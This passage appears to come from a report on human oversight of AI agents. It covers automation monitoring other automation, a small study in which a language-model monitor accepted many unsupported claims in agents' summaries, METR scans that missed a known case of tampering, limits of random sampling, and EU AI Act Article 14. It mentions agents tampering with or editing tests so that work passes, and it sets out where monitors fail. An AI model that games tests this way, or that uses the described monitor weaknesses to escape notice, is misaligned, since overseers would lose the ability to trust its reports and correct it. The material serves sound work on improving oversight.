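Woods draws on Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automated systems could obscure the misbehaviour of other automated systems, and that automatic safeguards could themselves fail or raise false alerts that prompted the wrong response. One of their themes is that people face new demands for observability when they supervise automation that monitors other automation. The supervisor has to know what the agents are doing, what the monitor has examined and whether the monitor's account is sound.

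A small check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich shows that a monitor can perform badly without anyone noticing. They had a language model decide whether the log supported claims in agents' summaries, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. They rejected 63 claims, 37 of which the model had accepted. Because they had checked, they knew not to draw conclusions from the model's verdicts. The result applies to one model and one set of instructions, and a different monitor might do much better.

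Woods's argument is compatible with the case for automated monitoring. Woods mainly warns about what the supervisor needs to see once automation does the monitoring, and the main reason to automate it is the volume of text. The evidence supports using models to locate suspicious passages more than accepting their interpretations of those passages. METR's analysis agents could search 1,300 transcripts, but they were poor judges of what an action meant.

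A display for such a monitor could show which transcripts it read in full, which it skipped, and the original passage behind each conclusion. Engineers could also add transcripts with known problems and report how many the monitor found. METR did something similar when it noticed that one of its scans had missed a known case of tampering. Reading a random sample also helps, but if a reviewer finds no tampering in 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the true rate could still be almost one in ten, at 95% confidence.

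Woods also proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which would help people track what a group of software agents will do given other events. They would extend the future-oriented displays he and Sarter wanted for cockpits. He reports that researchers have built individual examples but have no tools for making them at scale. With language-model agents, the designer would also need a prediction that does more than repeat the agent's stated plan. The designer might base part of that prediction on the agent's permissions, its queued tasks and the requests it has sent to other agents.

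### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these aims into legal duties for suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once those duties apply, suppliers will have to design the systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions the need to stay aware of automation bias.

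In human factors terms, the first group of duties concerns observability and the second directability. Many coding agents will fall outside the high-risk category, so the article indicates what the EU expects from oversight but does not apply to every agent. It also gives no measure of effective oversight. A complete log and a stop button might look like compliance, but the supervisor in the invoice example could have both and still miss the edited test.
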